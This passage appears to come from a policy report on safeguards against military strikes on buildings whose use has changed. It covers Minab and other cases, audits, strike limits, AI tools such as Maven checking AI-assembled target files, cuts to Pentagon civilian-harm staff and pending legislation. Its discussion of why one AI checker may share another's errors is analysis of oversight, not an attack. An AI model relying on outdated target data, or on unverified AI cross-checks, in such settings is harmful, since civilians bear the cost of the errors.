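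Confirming a target with independent sources can be difficult where a military has few of them, and two agencies may be relying on the same informant without knowing it. For a building in a town, though, a recent image and a local website may be enough.

### Corrections that reach every copy

The analyst's 2019 note about Minab would have been far more useful if it had marked every copy of the entry as disputed in the DIA's database, on Central Command's target list and in Maven. Everyone holding a copy would have had to acknowledge the change, and the entry would have stayed blocked until the DIA settled the question.

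Central Command's changes to Maven can't achieve this alone, because Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. When Maven flags an entry, it should therefore also send a change request to the organisation that controls that entry. Otherwise the next staff to use the database will start from the same outdated label.

Connecting the systems would be a large engineering job because hundreds of applications depend on MIDB. Connected systems could also spread a false correction as fast as a true one, which is a good reason to mark entries as disputed instead of deleting them. Ships and allied forces that are out of contact would still have old copies. Even so, this safeguard might have prevented both the Minab strike and the second bombing of the Red Cross warehouses in Kabul.

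### A strike limit and random audits

A command could limit each day's strikes on fixed targets to the number of records its staff have re-vetted. This would mainly restrict a command that had not checked its records in advance. In the earlier example, a team with 20 reviewer posts could check 120 records a day. If the team started 30 days before a war, it would have 3,600 checked records by the first morning, enough for a surprise attack on 1,000 targets.

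Such a command would have to leave some lawful targets alone for a while. How much this matters depends on what the extra strikes would achieve. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, a strike limit would often sacrifice little military advantage. A commander whose bases are under missile fire could reasonably disagree, and might need an exception for the sites behind the attack.

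A command could also raise its own limit by cutting each check from four hours to ten minutes. Random audits are the best protection against this. A separate team would pick records at random, investigate each building without seeing the earlier conclusion, and report how many records were wrong.

If the team audited 400 records from a list on which 4.9 per cent are outdated, it would find about 20 outdated records and could conclude that the true rate was probably between 3 and 7 per cent. At four hours per record, the audit would take 1,600 hours, or about one analyst's working year. It would correct only the records in the sample, but it would give commanders an estimate of the list's error rate, which the Pentagon has never published.

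The Pentagon's annual casualty reports can't provide that figure. The Pentagon counts civilian casualties when it concludes that they more likely than not occurred, so the reports omit mistaken strikes on empty buildings.

Audits can also test the reviewers. Airport security managers insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A military could test its reviewers the same way with invented outdated records, as long as it kept them in a training copy of the system. The audits Hudson proposes would come only after grave civilian harm. This report suggests random audits before anyone dies because so little is known about the error rate.

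### The safeguards compared

In the table, "inference" marks an idea drawn from the strikes, with no known official or expert sponsor.

| Safeguard | Status | Main cost | How it could fail | Strike it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Last-verified date** | Partly existing; Bo proposes flags for old data | Reconstructing dates for old records | Staff update the date after a glance | Minab |
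| **Expiry date** | Existing US rule, with no fixed number | About 4,000 hours a year per 1,000 records | Commander extends all deadlines at once | Minab |
| **Block with named overrides** | Block: inference; logs: Senate committee proposal | Delay to some lawful attacks | Routine or batch overrides | Minab, if CNN's sources are right |
| **Image comparison** | Existing technique, often only on request | Recent images and false alarms | Occupant changes but the building looks the same | Minab |
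| **School, hospital and map checks** | Targeting experts' proposal; Central Command has added open sources | Sorting out false matches | Missing, misplaced or invented listings | Minab, Belgrade |
| **Independent confirmation** | Partly existing | New intelligence collection | Hidden common source | Belgrade, Minab |
| **Linked corrections** | Inference | Connecting old systems | False corrections spread; some forces are offline | Minab, second Kabul strike |
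| **Strike limit** | Inference | Lawful targets left for later | Staff shorten the checks | Minab; possibly Belgrade, where planners needed more targets |
| **Random audits** | Inference; Hudson proposes audits after grave harm | About one analyst-year per 400 records | Auditors reuse the same data | None directly |

Kunduz is missing from the table because the hospital was already on the no-strike list.

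### Can AI check files that AI assembled?

An objection to Central Command's new tools is that one program may not catch another's mistake. If Maven builds a file from an old database entry and a language model then checks the file for contradictions, the model may find none, because everything in the file came from that entry.

Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Using another company's model as the checker is therefore only a partial solution.

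Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached a decision. Conventional planning, by contrast, has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise.

The objection is correct for a check that only rereads the file, but much weaker for one that brings in new evidence. Suppose a model checks the earlier list of 1,000 records, 49 of them outdated, and catches 90 per cent of the outdated records when it has recent evidence about the site. Without such evidence it catches none, however good it is. About five outdated records would remain if it had recent evidence for every site, about 27 if it had evidence for half the sites, and all 49 if it had none.

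The same is true of people. Clark's checks and balances offer little protection when every planner takes a building's function from the same database.

A command can make an AI check more independent by first hiding the building's old database label from the program. The program would classify the building's use from recent images and local sources, and only then compare the result with the database. It should also flag cases where it had no recent evidence for the reviewer, especially now that staff may trust Maven more because they have heard that it checks records.

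There is little field evidence for or against tools that re-check buildings. The early software that Shabibi studied in Somalia is a poor guide to the tools of 2026. But it had no proven benefit there, which is a good reason to ask for test results before accepting that the new checks work.

### The civilian-harm plan

The US military had been building a human check on its targeting before the war with Iran. In August 2022 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It built on work done in Trump's first administration under Austin's predecessors James Mattis, Mark Esper and Christopher Miller, as Air & Space Forces Magazine notes.

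The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be finished by the end of September 2025 (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2026). It called for planners to map civilians' locations in real time and study the risks to them in depth before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

By October 2024 the military had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 positions, according to the Stimson Center (2024), a Washington think tank. The new staff worked with commanders on target planning, helped confirm that targets were military, and contributed to no-strike lists. During US strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, Central Command expanded its targeting process with civilian environment teams, which studied how people lived near the targets, and red teams, which challenged the planners' assumptions.

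A red team was probably the closest thing the US military had to someone assigned to ask whether a building was still a barracks. This safeguard also doesn't depend on anyone first noticing that the building's use has changed.

The plan also created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and collected lessons from past operations. Congress made the centre a legal requirement in the defence act for 2023.

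Progress was slow even before the cuts. The Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The committee in charge took until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began, to decide which offices were responsible for completing the actions.

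### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but the department had already stopped holding the committee's meetings, moved or lost many of the staff, and ended funding for a database of civilian harm that was due to open on 1 October 2025.

The centre shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, although its figures imply more than three-quarters. Zhang's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026) reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. A US official also told NPR that Central Command had only one such staff member, and that commands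 were paying for analysts from their own budgets.

One Army official defended the centre's move into another part of the Army as streamlining, while another called it "strategic sidelining", according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). The annual report attributes the cuts to a "realignment of priorities and resources" and notes that some commands kept part of their staff. The under secretary for policy told the Inspector General that reviews were under way, and rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan to comply with the law.

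The Inspector General found that the department lacked many of the people and tools it needed to carry out its own policy on civilian harm. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands said that the cuts also increased the risk to US personnel and missions. Streamlining would be a fair defence of the cuts if other staff had taken over the work. It doesn't have to be done in a central office, and a planner who sits with the targeting staff may have more influence than an expert in Washington.

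Officials told Turse that the nine remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab (*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026). Wes Bryant, who led the centre's civilian harm assessments until he lost his job in 2025, said the Pentagon kept the office mainly so it could claim to follow the law. Bryant has an obvious grievance, but the Inspector General also warned that the department might not be complying with the policy that federal law requires.

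Current and former officials told Allam that the full programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. That is plausible across all operations, but it is less certain that the programme would have prevented the strike on one building in Minab. At four hours a check, Central Command's ten specialists could have re-checked about 100 records in a 40-hour week if they did nothing else. One person could have re-checked ten. The full team would have needed ten weeks to get through 1,000 targets, so it would have had to choose the right ones to check first. An ordinary building on the edge of a base, in a town, would have been a sensible choice.

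### The move to AI tools

In its last well-staffed year, the centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, which adds information about civilian life to the map that commanders use. It also built a prototype AI assistant to analyse such information. In a 2025 exercise, the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate this information by 97 per cent, and three Army corps asked for access to improved versions.

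If re-vetting sped up by the same proportion, a four-hour check would take about seven minutes. The 20-post team could then check 4,000 records a day instead of 120, which would remove most of the conflict between speed and checking. But the annual report measures only time. It doesn't give the assistant's error rate or show that validating this information is as hard as determining who occupies a building.

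The annual report covers the year to September 2025, so the layer existed in some form at least five months before the Minab strike. The centre had adapted a version for specialists at regional headquarters that had recently adopted Maven. It is not publicly known whether the layer included the school, or whether Central Command used it when planning the attack. Central Command had one specialist left, so it had few people to keep such a map up to date or act on what it showed.

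### Rules now under discussion

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it applies to autonomous weapons. It mostly does not cover platforms such as Maven, which produce target lists for people to approve. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026.

Congress is considering changes in the defence authorisation bill for 2027. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

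The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive's approach to software that recommends targets or helps develop them. Clark called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer, supports oversight but worries that officials will be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improves.

The Senate committee's text would require human supervision, a way to stop a system, and tests under realistic conditions. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The repository may be the most useful safeguard against outdated records, because staff could report each converted building they caught before a strike. The tests could also include outdated records. But the Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut in the budget of the office that would oversee the tests, according to the Arms Control Association.

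Both versions also address Minab. The Senate bill would withhold 75 per cent of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon hands over the unredacted investigation, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House committee's bill requires transparency and reporting on the investigation, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military used Maven to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reports.

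None of the provisions these accounts describe sets a maximum age for target data, and neither does Human Rights Watch's proposal that commanders should not rely solely on AI recommendations. The Pentagon already says that people make the final decisions, but an officer can rely on an outdated record as easily as a program can.

International talks are even further from producing such a rule. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on military AI, under which states should train staff to recognise automation bias and use data sources that their own defence personnel can audit. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on military AI, but the United States and China did not. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 and asked for states' views. A separate UN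 group in Geneva has been negotiating over autonomous weapons, a category that excludes most software that only advises people.

None of these texts limits how old a target record may be. The closest rule is still in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standards, which let each command decide how current its data must be.
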